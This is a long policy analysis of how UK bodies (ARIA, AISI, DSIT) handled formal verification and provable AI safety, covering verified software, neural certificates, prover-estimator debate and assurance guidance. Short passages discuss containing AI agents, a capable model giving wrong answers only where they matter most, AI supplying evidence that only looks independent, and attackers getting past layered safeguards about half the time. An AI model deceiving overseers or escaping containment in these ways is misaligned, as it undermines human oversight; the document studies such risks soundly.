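The programme therefore stays at level 4, research without a stated route into rules. ARIA asks applicants how they would get their work into wide use, and suggests spin-out companies, partnerships and contributions to existing software projects, but it does not ask for a route through a regulator.

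### Verified software and a verified AI model

Proving something about software that an AI wrote is very different from proving that the AI is safe. Suppose an AI agent writes a program that unpacks compressed files, and the program must never write outside its own memory, whatever its input. Because the code is fixed and the processor's instructions have exact definitions, a proof checker can verify a proof of this. It would reject a false proof even if the agent were careless or hostile.

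This had become practical by spring 2026. The blog post *who watches the watchers* describes how ten AI agents autonomously built and proved a version of zlib, a compression library.

Engineers could try to prove the same memory property for the software that runs a chatbot. But the proof would hold even if the chatbot explained how to make a poison. Ruling that out would again require them to specify harm, which is difficult. The chatbot's behaviour also comes from billions of numbers set by training, so there is no human design for the proof to follow.

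A neural network that controls a power grid is somewhere in between. Its task is narrow enough to specify, but Ammann warns that a direct proof of stability may be intractable. The thesis proposes "neural certificates" instead. Engineers train a second network to produce a mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check.

A simplified certificate for the earlier grid example would give every state of the grid a score, subject to four conditions:

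- the score is never negative;
- it is at most 1 when the run starts;
- it is at least 1,000,000 whenever the frequency is outside the permitted band;
- until a breach happens, it does not rise on average from one step to the next.

If we stop each run at its first breach, or at the end of the hour if there is none, the average final score can't be more than 1, because the score started at 1 or less and never rose on average. If the probability of a breach is p, the breaches alone add at least p × 1,000,000 to that average, so p is at most one in a million. The checker has to confirm the four conditions across the whole world model, but it doesn't have to follow every path the grid might take.

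Engineers can also prove things about the software around an AI model. ARIA lists containing AI agents among the subjects of its eight new projects. A verified container might guarantee that an agent can't open a network connection without permission, whatever the agent is trying to do. Such a container is probably the closest thing left to the gatekeeper, but it would not stop an agent from giving bad advice to an authorised user.

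The new plan also relies on AI models being fairly trustworthy. Ammann writes that people don't need to trust the agents blindly, but that the agents' usefulness depends on how "aligned and reliable" they are. One open question in the thesis is whether ARIA should assume that frontier models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030". As AI takes over the search for proofs, trust in the results depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which AI agents will help to write.

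### The October 2026 proofs for 123 libraries

The best evidence that the narrower goal had become practical came from industry. On 22 October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the formal-methods firm Theorem announced that Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). Such proofs had historically taken experts years.

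The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by "fuzzing", or feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Each fuzz test enters a library at a particular point. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how the companies turned these tests into proofs. They stated each test's expected outcome as a property of the compiled program. Claude then wrote a proof of that property, and the small core of the Rocq proof checker checked it. The work took a few weeks.

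For each of 239 entry points, the proof shows that the test program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. Fuzzing could never establish this, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the proof's length as 180 million lines, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion. Nobody will read that much proof code, so trust in the result depends on the small program that checks the proof.

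The proofs cover only about two entry points per library, so they do not rule out bugs that can only be reached another way. A library could also return a wrong answer without crashing, and the proof would still hold unless the test checks the answer. The companies modelled each program as running in a single thread on Linux, with a fixed memory budget and a RISC-V processor. Claude patched some of the bugs, and in those cases the guarantee applies to the repaired code, not to copies already in use.

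RISC-V is simpler to model than x86, which far more deployed machines use, but the choice of processor soon looked less restrictive. Eight days later, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a machine-checked proof covering a complete Linux program on x86. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind. Human experts guided the AI models in that project, which has so far covered one program, compared with Anthropic and Theorem's 123 libraries.

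### Whether the original bet now looks safer

The sceptics of 2024 were wrong about one important part of ARIA's original bet, which is now less speculative. Dalrymple's plan needed AI to find long proofs that a simple program could check, and AI now does this for real software in weeks.

The plan also needed people to write down the right requirements, and the evidence on this is less encouraging. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three sets of AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark that tests whether AI can write code together with proofs. They found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted. Some disputes came from different but defensible readings of the same task. People working on a safety-critical project would presumably check their specifications more carefully. Still, they would find it much harder to agree on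 a definition of harmful advice than on what a piece of code should do.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. They discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude translate the code of one of the company's software kits into formal logic, and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They think the bugs are real and the method is excellent for finding them, but say it doesn't yet establish that the code is correct. Their employer sells formal verification, so it benefits if customers believe experts are still necessary. The audit of CLEVER gives some independent support for their view.

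The October results do not address the safety of a neural network's behaviour or the accuracy of a world model. The 123 libraries needed only a model of a processor and an operating system, which people designed and documented. A grid needs a model of weather, demand and equipment failures, and a chatbot needs a model of its users. The original bet is therefore less speculative now for software, and somewhat less speculative for narrow controllers whose surroundings engineers can model. It is almost as speculative as before for general-purpose AI, which is what a law on frontier models would cover.

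The results also raise the question of whether ARIA should still fund work on proving ordinary software correct, since it is supposed to fund things that would be unlikely to happen without it. Dalrymple cancelled the machine-learning strand because he expected AI companies to produce the same abilities anyway, and that reasoning could now apply to software proofs too. ARIA's most distinctive remaining work may be the theory behind the toolkit. This theory aims to handle uncertainty and physical processes as well as code, and a guarantee for the grid would need it.

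### Whether ministers had a part in the change

In its accounts of the change, ARIA mentions no minister or government department, either as a cause or as someone it consulted. Dalrymple described the end of the machine-learning strand as the result of one conversation among colleagues and one call to the chief executive. He could easily have left out a courtesy call to DSIT in a short interview, but his description makes a formal consultation unlikely, and the 2022 Act did not require one.

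No minister is known to have commented publicly on the change. Three of the parliamentary replies described earlier came in the nine weeks after the November announcement, and none mentioned that ARIA had just cancelled the part of its programme meant to train AI systems with safety guarantees. There is also no sign that ministers asked what would replace the gatekeeper, which they would have had good reason to do if they had been counting on it for a future law.

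## The AI Security Institute's research grants and the scientific advice on guarantees

Ministers were more directly associated with AISI's research funding than with ARIA's. AISI sits inside a government department, and ministers announce its grants in their own names. Its main grant programme, the Alignment Project, funds research on alignment, or getting AI systems to act as people intend and keeping them under human control. Some of the researchers it funds are looking for mathematical guarantees.

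### The Alignment Project's money and research areas

AISI launched the project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. The first backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, UKRI and ARIA. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million each, and Amazon offered up to £5 million of computing time.

In February 2026 the total rose to £27 million and AISI made its first 60 awards, which average about £450,000. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, AISI shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications from 42 countries. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund, so a substantial part of the money comes from companies that a law on frontier AI would regulate.

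The government said at the time that a second round would open in the summer. By August, a notice on UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme as unlikely in 2026, although AISI expected to offer other academic grants.

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists subjects roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. The search for guarantees is mostly at the theoretical end, in complexity theory, the study of how much computing a problem needs. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* states that high-assurance alignment "will require formal guarantees" as well as observation. The institute wants proofs of when a person or a weak AI system can reliably supervise a stronger one, and of when this is impossible.

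Two other UK AISI areas have related aims. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* calls for proofs that an AI agent can't exploit the rewards it is trained on. *Learning Theory* focuses more on why a model that did well in training may act unsafely in a different setting. A proof about a model's behaviour in use would probably need a theory of this kind, because the behaviour comes from training.

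AISI described three of the 60 grants in detail, and none of them is meant to certify a model already in use. The closest to a quantitative guarantee is a Stanford project on a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. Knowing the distribution would help to calculate the chance of a bad result, though someone would still have to define which results count as bad. Another grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

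### What a theorem about debate would prove

The complexity theory agenda covers debate more than any other topic. In debate's original form, two AI systems argue before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that a person who couldn't find the right answer alone can still recognise a flaw when the opposing system points it out.

A long argument can defeat this. Suppose a dishonest debater supports a false conclusion with 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither side can tell which. The honest opponent may know the conclusion is false, but if it picks a step at random, it will miss the error 99 times out of 100.

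Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a different game in 2025, called prover-estimator debate, to deal with this:

1. The prover answers a question and breaks its argument into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a claim whose probability it considers wrong, and the two play again on that claim.
4. Once a claim is simple enough, a person judges it.

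In the example, the estimator can give each step a 99 per cent probability of being right. If it treats the steps as independent, the probability that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The estimator can therefore cast doubt on the conclusion without finding the error. The prover could win by showing that a particular estimate is wrong, but it hasn't found the error either.

The main theorem shows that, under several assumptions, the prover's claims are correct most of the time in equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its strategy.

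The most important assumption is stability, and the same arithmetic shows why. If an honest prover offers 100 true steps and the estimator gives each a 99 per cent probability of being true, the correct conclusion also gets a probability of 37 per cent. So the theorem covers only questions whose answers don't depend on small errors in the estimates.

Independent evidence can provide that stability. If five independent arguments are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time, but if all five rely on the same source, the majority is wrong 10 per cent of the time. AISI lists how to tell these two cases apart as an open problem, and warns that an AI system could supply evidence that only looks independent.

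The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover, and the existing proof that a suitable estimator exists uses an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially. The prover has to judge probabilities accurately. Both players have to know where the argument is fragile, which AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. Systematic mistakes by the human judges are another problem. AISI also says the debate "could output anything" when a question has no perfect answer.

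Even if all these conditions held, being right "most of the time" might not be enough, because a capable model could give wrong answers only in the cases that matter most. Someone would also have to show that real training reaches the equilibrium. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for weaker guarantees where a direct proof isn't feasible, including a proof that a system gets closer to its specification with more data or computing, but the debate theorem doesn't yet provide such a proof.

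A regulator would therefore get a theorem about a training method, not a certificate for a finished model. To rely on the theorem, the regulator would need evidence that the developer had used the method and that the theorem's assumptions were true of the model in question. AISI itself regards all existing debate protocols as insufficient in some way.

### What ministers said about the money

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, spoke of national security at the launch. In the UK government's announcement, he said the fund would make AI "more reliable, more trustworthy" and better able to deliver growth, public services and skilled jobs. The announcement also promoted scientific leadership, calling Britain "uniquely positioned to lead this global effort". It did not mention future rules for developers.

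The extension in February 2026 was similar. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the deputy prime minister, David Lammy, said that safety should be "baked into" AI from the outset. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that trust was one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption and that alignment research "tackles this head-on". On this account, the research helps the economy by making people willing to use AI, and that applies equally whether it produces proofs, better tests or better training methods.

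At the launch, ARIA's Ammann hoped for "mathematically rigorous understanding and assurances". Two of the project's advisers, the computer scientists Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, went further in statements published by UK AISI, praising approaches that seek "provable guarantees of alignment". Officials had written the need for formal guarantees into the research agenda, so the idea had reached the department, but ministers did not mention it in their statements.

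The next large sum came from the Burnham government. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, promised AISI an additional £120 million for testing and research, including "developing technical standards to ensure risks are mitigated". No earlier announcement had come as close to the language of compliance. But the Treasury linked the standards to testing new AI systems, and did not say that they would involve proof or that companies would have to meet them. Twelve days before the announcement, AISI had published its view of good technical practice for developers.

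The Alignment Project belongs at level 4, research without a stated route into rules, because neither the agenda nor the announcements identify a regulator or legal power that would use a proof. Ministers could create a short route if they wanted one, since AISI's staff already advise the government and work with developers.

### What the international reports told ministers

Ministers also had scientific advice on what AI safety methods could do. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, governments agreed to support an international report on the subject, with Bengio as chair. AISI has provided staff for its secretariat, and DSIT published each edition in its research series. The experts had full control of the content and did not recommend policies.

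Supporters of formal guarantees were well placed to make their case. Bengio and Dalrymple had co-written the 2024 framework for guaranteed-safe AI, and Dalrymple was a senior adviser to the first two editions while running ARIA's programme.

The interim edition came out in May 2024, when Michelle Donelan was technology secretary. Bengio (2024) wrote in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that developers could use, and "regulators can require", various technical methods, but that all of them had limitations. Bengio applied this judgement to every method and did not single out proof as unusually weak. In her foreword, Donelan called the report a valuable input for "the challenging policy choices that lie ahead", but did not say what those choices were.

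The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025 and brought together 96 experts. Kyle wrote a joint foreword with the French AI minister. They noted that experts still disagreed about where frontier AI was heading, and wrote that nobody would adopt the technology without safety, because "safety brings trust!" According to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critique of this edition, one of the report's main conclusions was that current methods could not reliably prevent even "overtly unsafe outputs". If so, developers could not prove that a general-purpose model would avoid subtler failures.

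*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, November 2025) dealt specifically with technical safeguards but did not discuss formal verification or quantitative guarantees. It described developers as relying on "defence-in-depth", which means layering several imperfect safeguards so that one may catch what another misses.

Layering safeguards does not guarantee safety. If three safeguards each miss one attack in 100 and fail independently, only one attack in a million gets through all three. But attackers can design an attack to break each layer in turn, and the failures are then no longer independent. Bengio and colleagues reported that skilled attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time.

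They also wrote that it remained difficult to specify the desired behaviour precisely enough for models to show it reliably across real-world uses. This is the specification problem again, which a better proof tool would not solve. They found that several leading developers had begun to refer to safety cases, but that the suitability of these for general-purpose AI was contested.

The update covered developments since January 2025, so the omission may only mean that formal verification of AI models had not advanced much that year. The omission is still reasonable evidence that the experts did not see proof as a working option. The next full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026.

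A separate series of expert statements addressed formal verification directly. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as giving a complete guarantee under specified assumptions. It concludes that strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems is "not possible" with current models and methods. The series was not advice to the British government, but Bengio was the first-listed author of the 2025 edition, which the November update cites.

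A year later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, still found that such methods were not "common or practical for frontier AI systems". Both editions described better prospects for proving properties of code written by AI and of the software that contains an AI system. Anthropic and Theorem's proofs for 123 libraries, two months after the 2026 edition, fit that distinction because they concerned ordinary programs and not a model's behaviour.

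### Whether the advice justified leaving guarantees out of law

The advice gave ministers a good reason not to require proof that a general-purpose model is safe. No company could have proved that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, so a law demanding such a proof would have worked as a ban. If Parliament had instead let companies choose what to prove, they could have picked something easy, such as that a server never crashes.

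Some people would welcome a law that kept models without a safety proof off the market. If developers must demonstrate safety, as Dalrymple and colleagues propose for the riskiest or most capable systems, a missing proof is a reason to hold back the model rather than drop the requirement. *Affirmative safety* (2024) suggests that regulators could require formal, verifiable arguments that developers understand their systems' internals, though it acknowledges that few formal guarantees existed for frontier systems. The disagreement is largely about how dangerous the models are, and evidence that proofs are not ready doesn't settle that question.

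There is a much weaker case against less strict rules. Ministers could have accepted proof as one way of meeting a broader duty without requiring it, as DO-333 does for aircraft software. They could also have asked for proofs about containment software, where the experts thought verification more promising. Lawmakers elsewhere had required tests despite their well-known weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues noted in the November update that South Korea's AI law includes requirements for evaluation before deployment.

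There is also no sign that ministers used the advice to justify leaving proof out of a bill, though it would have been respectable to say that the methods weren't ready. Donelan and Kyle praised the reports for building shared understanding, and neither foreword mentions formal guarantees.

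## The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025

Starmer's government published its main AI strategy, the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), in the same month that the first full international safety report came out. The plan contains 50 recommendations, mostly about computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in public services. Eight are listed under regulation, safety and assurance, and none of the 50 concerns formal proof.

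### An adviser's plan that ministers adopted

Kyle commissioned the plan from Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, on 26 July 2024, three weeks after Labour took office. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: terms of reference* (2024) set out his remit, which was to build a competitive AI industry and get more people and organisations using AI. It included regulatory reform only as something that might help adoption, alongside data and infrastructure. It did not cover how developers might show that their models were safe.

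When Kyle announced the commission in a statement to Parliament, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), he also promised a law placing requirements on developers of the most powerful models. The government handled growth and frontier safety separately from the start, and the law, which it later delayed, was the natural place for any rule about guarantees. The omission of proof from the growth plan is therefore weaker evidence than its omission from a paper on frontier safety would be.

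The UK government's website labels the plan an "independent report", and Clifford wrote parts of it in the first person. But DSIT officials supported his work, and Kyle wrote the foreword and presented the plan to Parliament. On its own, the plan is evidence of what an adviser wanted. It became government policy through the UK government's formal reply, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025), in which Starmer endorsed it.

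The law firm Wiggin's commentary, *AI Opportunities Action Plan is published*, counted 47 recommendations that ministers agreed with. They partly accepted two more, and on copyright they pointed to a consultation they had already launched. Agreement sometimes committed them to little. Clifford had suggested that public contracts for AI should set standards and requirements, which is one way a government can demand evidence of safety without passing a law. The full reply was "Agree. DSIT will procure smartly from the AI ecosystem."

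### The recommendations on safety and regulation

Recommendations 23 to 30 make up the plan's section on regulation, safety and assurance. Number 24 is about copyright, and number 30 is about the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science and AI. The government's January 2025 response gave no funding figures for the other six, so the figures below come from the government's review a year later.

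| No. | What Clifford recommended | The government's answer, January 2025 | Money reported, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | Support AISI and expand its research on model testing, basic safety and society's resilience | Agreed. Spending Reviews would settle the funding. DSIT would consult on a law for the most powerful models and intended to make AISI a statutory body | £240 million |
| 25 | Fund regulators to build up their AI expertise | Agreed. Departments would work out what their regulators needed | £3.6 million and £8.9 million, from two funds |
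| 26 | Include safe AI innovation in departments' guidance to regulators | Agreed, where there was a need and the law allowed it | None given |
| 27 | Speed up AI in priority sectors, for instance through sandboxes (supervised trials under adapted rules) | Agreed. DSIT would identify the sectors | None given |
| 28 | Require regulators to report each year on how they have enabled AI innovation | Agreed, but departments would "request" the reports | None given |
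| 29 | Invest in new assurance tools and build government-backed ones | Agreed. DSIT would seek more money for AISI's grants and continue its existing work on assurance | £11 million |

Only recommendation 23 of the plan deals with frontier models. In it, Clifford urged the government to quickly clarify how it would regulate them, and said a top priority for any such regulation should be to preserve "the capability, trust and collaboration" that AISI had built up. That priority concerns the institute's relationship with AI companies and leaves open what evidence the companies should have to supply.

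Recommendations 25 to 28 are about getting regulators to support the adoption of AI. Clifford suspected that some regulators would still lack the incentive, and suggested that the government might then need a central body with a "higher risk tolerance". This body could license pilot products that break a sector's existing rules, and would take on liability for the risks. That liability would give it a strong interest in worst cases, where a proof is most useful, but Clifford did not discuss what evidence applicants should provide. Ministers did not take up the central body in their response, but they later sought views on a similar scheme called the AI Growth Lab.

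### Where proof, guarantees and ARIA appear

Neither formal verification nor Safeguarded AI appears in the plan, the response or the one-year review. In the plan, Clifford used "guarantee" only about access to computing power in allied countries, and "proof" only in the phrase "proof of concept". The nearest reference is in the review, which expresses a hope for global standards for "testing, verification and validation". This is a stock engineering phrase for checking a product against its requirements, and it covers tests at least as readily as proofs.

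The plan mentions ARIA once, in Recommendation 3, which called for directors who would allocate public computing power with the sort of independence that ARIA gives its programme directors. The response does not mention the agency, and the review mentions it only for a fellowship that brings in AI talent. Clifford evidently admired how ARIA worked, but he did not include its research on guarantees in the strategy. None of the three documents mentions formal proof, so all are at level 5 on the five-level scale.

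The omission is most noticeable on computer security. Recommendation 5 asked the government to reduce the security risks of AI infrastructure. By January 2026, DSIT, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre had set up a research programme on secure AI computing systems. Verified software is an obvious candidate for such work, and ARIA was already moving Safeguarded AI towards it. The review doesn't describe the programme's methods, so they may include formal verification.

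### Safety as a way to speed up adoption

Clifford accepted that the government must protect people from the most significant risks of AI, but his main argument for safety work was economic. He wrote that good regulation and effective assurance tools can "fuel fast, wide and safe development and adoption of AI". The stated purpose of recommendation 29 was to increase trust and adoption. He also judged underinvesting in AI to be much riskier than doing too much.

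Kyle's statement to Parliament that day, published as the UK government's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025), had a similar emphasis. He said that Britain had "led the world on AI safety" and now had a responsibility to lead in seizing the opportunities. He then listed four decisions: zones for data centres, more public computing power, a council on AI's energy needs, and a team to support British AI companies. He left out the recommendations on assurance and AISI.

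If safety work is meant to get people using AI within a few years, its methods have to be ready by then. Ministers set spring 2026 as the delivery date for recommendation 29, but Dalrymple had said in 2024 that ARIA's research might open up new options in three to ten years, which meant 2027 at the earliest.

Tests also answer most of a buyer's questions better than formal proofs do. One of Clifford's examples was a Department for Education marking tool, which was 92 per cent accurate in a pilot on nine-year-olds' literacy work. To check that figure, an assessor could have teachers mark a random sample of n pieces of work and compare the results. The 95 per cent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ n), so roughly 700 pieces would be enough to estimate the accuracy to within two percentage points. A proof would not help here, because the right mark depends on a teacher's judgement.

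Claims like this about average performance take far less testing than the grid controller's one-in-a-million limit, which needed about three million hours without a failure. Formal guarantees are mainly worth the effort for rare disasters, whereas Clifford's remit was to spread useful tools through schools, hospitals and businesses.

For frontier AI, Clifford wanted Britain to have "national champions" among the leading companies, partly so that it would have a say in future AI's "values, safety and governance". Recommendation 50 proposed a unit to invest in such companies and work with them, and the government later backed it with up to £500 million. An investor can influence a company's approach to safety without a compliance standard, but only if the company wants the investment.

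### Whether recommendation 29 left room for formal methods

The first half of recommendation 29 called for support for "emerging safety research and methods", which described ARIA's work. The second half called for tools that "assess whether AI systems perform as claimed and work as intended", which, taken literally, includes formal verification. A tool to prove that a drone's controller never steers it out of its permitted airspace would have qualified under either half. Clifford had named drones, autonomous vehicles and robotics as promising subjects for sandboxes.

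The grants he wanted to expand could have paid for some work of this kind. They were for "systemic" safety, which the AI Security Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* describes as covering the wider risks of using AI, beyond what individual models can do. These include risks to critical infrastructure, the setting for several of ARIA's proposed demonstrations. The institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 awards of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total. ARIA's first call for theory offered an average of roughly £220,000 to £350,000 per award, so a systemic safety grant could have paid for a small theoretical project. It would not have paid for a verified firewall, since ARIA gives each of its cybersecurity teams at least £2.5 million.

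This reading is possible but weak, because wording broad enough to include formal proof also includes audits, questionnaires and ordinary tests, all of which were closer to being ready. In their answer, ministers promised to look for more grant money and to explore ways of growing the market for AI safety products, but did not say which tools the government would build. There was also no requirement that the tools could be used to meet. Unlike DO-333, recommendation 29 neither named proof as a method nor tied it to a certification process. But it left officials free to fund proof-based tools later without asking ministers for a new policy.

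### Clifford's two roles

Clifford chaired ARIA throughout his work on the plan. He became chair on 15 August 2022, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, and stayed until 2026. He also advised Starmer on AI, and Research Live's *Government's AI adviser to depart for personal reasons* reported that he would leave that role at the end of July 2025. The overlap between the ARIA post and the plan was public, since Kyle mentioned the post in both his statements about the plan.

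Safeguarded AI is absent from the plan, although the plan's author must have known about it. ARIA had launched the programme three months before Kyle commissioned him, and he discussed the agency's programmes with a House of Lords committee two months before the plan came out.

The overlap is weak evidence that Clifford considered formal guarantees and rejected them. The UK government's *Innovation heavyweights appointed to lead new Advanced Research and Invention Agency* described the chair as the steward of ARIA's governance, while the chief executive would set its agenda and direct its funding. Clifford had not picked the programme and had no special duty to promote it. He may also have had good reason not to mention it, because recommending his own agency's research to the minister who funded it would have looked like a conflict of interest.

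The terms of reference made officials responsible for working with Clifford on such conflicts, but do not record what they decided about ARIA. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that when he joined Anthropic in 2026, the business and science department at first let him remain as ARIA's chair if he stepped back from any business where a conflict could arise. If officials made a similar arrangement in 2024, he would have left Safeguarded AI out of the plan whatever he thought of it.

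He also had ties to AISI. The Next Web credits him with building much of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which became AISI. His connections alone therefore don't explain why the plan gave AISI its own recommendation and ARIA's safety research none. AISI was already testing models before their release, which suited a plan about the next few years.

### The one-year review of January 2026

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026) reported that ministers had met 38 of the 50 commitments. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *AI report card update* (2026) noted that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation.

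AISI, which had more than 100 researchers, was the main success on safety. The review listed the Alignment Project among AISI's achievements but did not mention the project's work on formal guarantees.

Under recommendation 29, the government listed a roadmap for independent assurance firms, a new Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory, and an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund. The fund was less than a fifth the size of Safeguarded AI and had not yet opened for applications. Officials were considering using it to try out assurance products at the government's AI Adoption Hubs, again tying safety to adoption.

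Kendall, by then technology secretary, wrote in her foreword that Britain would succeed only if people had "the confidence this technology is safe" and support through the changes it brought. She went on to describe two measures, a unit studying AI's effect on jobs and a training scheme for 10 million workers. These might reassure people about their livelihoods, but they would not show whether an AI system was safe.

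The review did not mention the promised law. In response to recommendation 23, ministers had said they would consult on legislation for the most powerful models and intended to put AISI on a statutory footing, with delivery due in spring 2025. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) observed that July that the government had yet to act on its promise to regulate frontier development. techUK's *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026) still listed regulatory uncertainty among the problems the government was working on. The missing law mattered more to provable safety than the missing references to formal verification, because frontier developers had no legal duty that a proof could help them meet.

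## AI assurance policy and the third-party assurance roadmap

Formal verification has probably come closest to official recognition in Britain through guidance on AI assurance. From 2021 to 2024, the guidance listed it among the techniques companies could use to show that an AI system is trustworthy. DSIT's September 2025 plan for the firms that sell assurance services left formal verification out.

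### Formal verification in the guidance of 2021 to 2024

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government advisory body, started the series in December 2021. The extended version of CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) lists nine techniques. The last is formal verification, which CDEI defined as checking whether a system "satisfies some requirements using the formal methods of mathematics". CDEI gave the example of Imandra, whose software tries to prove properties of algorithms automatically.

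CDEI arranged assurance techniques along a spectrum from impact assessments to formal verification. Impact assessments rely on expert judgement about harms that nobody can observe yet, while formal verification is for subjects that people can measure objectively and with a high degree of certainty. CDEI warned that formal verification is ineffective for anything ambiguous or subjective, and said that nobody can formally guarantee that an AI system's outputs are fair.

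The warning is sensible, but the example is slightly too strong. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on income, missed payments and part-time work, and the formula does not include sex. It is easy to prove that two applicants who differ only in sex get the same score. But if the formula deducts points for part-time work, and more women than men work part-time, many people would still call it unfair. So it is possible to prove that a formula has a precise fairness property, but not that the property matches what people mean by fairness.

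In June 2023 DSIT published its *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, a collection of case studies. The portfolio repeats CDEI's definition word for word and marks formal verification as usable at four of the seven stages in a system's life, from design to live operation. DSIT said that including a case study did not mean the government endorsed the technique or the company. In spring 2026, formal verification was still one of eleven techniques by which visitors could filter the portfolio's search page, *AI assurance techniques*.

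The most direct advice came in February 2024, under Sunak's government. DSIT's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) includes formal verification among six techniques that organisations "should consider" when they develop or deploy AI. Its definition is looser than CDEI's because it says that formal verification "often" uses mathematical methods and proofs.

DSIT did not return to the technique in the guide's more practical sections. It listed impact assessments, bias audits and performance testing as examples of ways to evaluate models and systems. A page on frontier AI mentions safety testing, evaluations, transparency and AISI's work, but does not suggest trying to prove a frontier model safe.

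### What legal weight the listing had

The listing had no legal force of its own. Companies could ignore the advice to consider formal verification without breaking any rule, and following it did not oblige a regulator to accept the result.

There is still a case for putting the 2024 guide at level 2 on the five-level scale, where official guidance names proof as a way to comply. DSIT wrote that assurance helps organisations demonstrate compliance with existing and any relevant future regulation. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, wrote in the foreword that it could help regulators "to monitor compliance". Since the guide lists formal verification as a technique, it could be read as saying that a proof may help a company comply.

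But level 2 needs a particular requirement for the proof to meet, and DSIT did not name one. It also gave no criteria for a good proof. Aircraft makers had no such criteria before DO-333 either, but they had a certification authority to persuade, while developers of general-purpose AI models had no equivalent.

DSIT itself wrote that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". Using a bias audit as its example, it listed standards for defining bias, measuring it and managing it within an organisation, and asked how much bias is acceptable. Equivalent standards for formal verification would have to settle, among other things, how to check a world model against reality and what probability of failure is acceptable.

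Standards can also give a technique legal weight. CDEI described the "presumption of conformity", under which the law presumes that a company meeting a designated technical standard also meets the essential legal requirements behind it. It cited the EU's AI Act, then a draft, as an example. Under a British AI law of this kind, ministers could have designated a standard on formal proof and reached level 2 fairly quickly. Britain had no such law, so there were no legal requirements for such a standard to satisfy.

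The guidance therefore falls just short of level 2. It shows that officials knew about formal verification and considered it a legitimate technique. It shows much less about ministers, because neither Camrose nor Chris Philp, the minister who introduced the 2021 roadmap, mentioned formal verification in his foreword. In the foreword to the shorter version of CDEI's roadmap, Philp described the information that assurance provides as "a market-based complement to more formal regulation". He also expected assurance to help companies meet their regulatory obligations, so he did not see it as purely voluntary.

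### The roadmap of September 2025

Labour's main policy on AI assurance was DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published on 3 September 2025. It follows from recommendation 29 of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and concerns independent firms that check AI systems built or used by others.

DSIT counted more than 524 companies in the British assurance market and put the market's gross value added, the value of what the companies produce minus the cost of what they buy in, at £1.01 billion in 2024. It thought the figure could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fell, which would require growth of about 30 per cent a year for 11 years. In the same document, DSIT also cites an estimate of 161 UK-based assurance firms and does not explain the difference.

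A large assurance market would not necessarily make AI safer. DSIT admitted that the quality of assurance services was "currently unclear", and cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. CDEI had warned in 2021 that companies could choose checks that helped their reputations and avoid more important ones.

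Quality was the first of four barriers DSIT identified. The second was skills, since firms struggled to find people who understood machine learning, law and governance. The third was access to information, because companies are reluctant to show outsiders their data and models. The last was innovation, because DSIT expected AI to match or exceed human performance on most cognitive tasks in the near future and thought existing assurance methods would not keep up.

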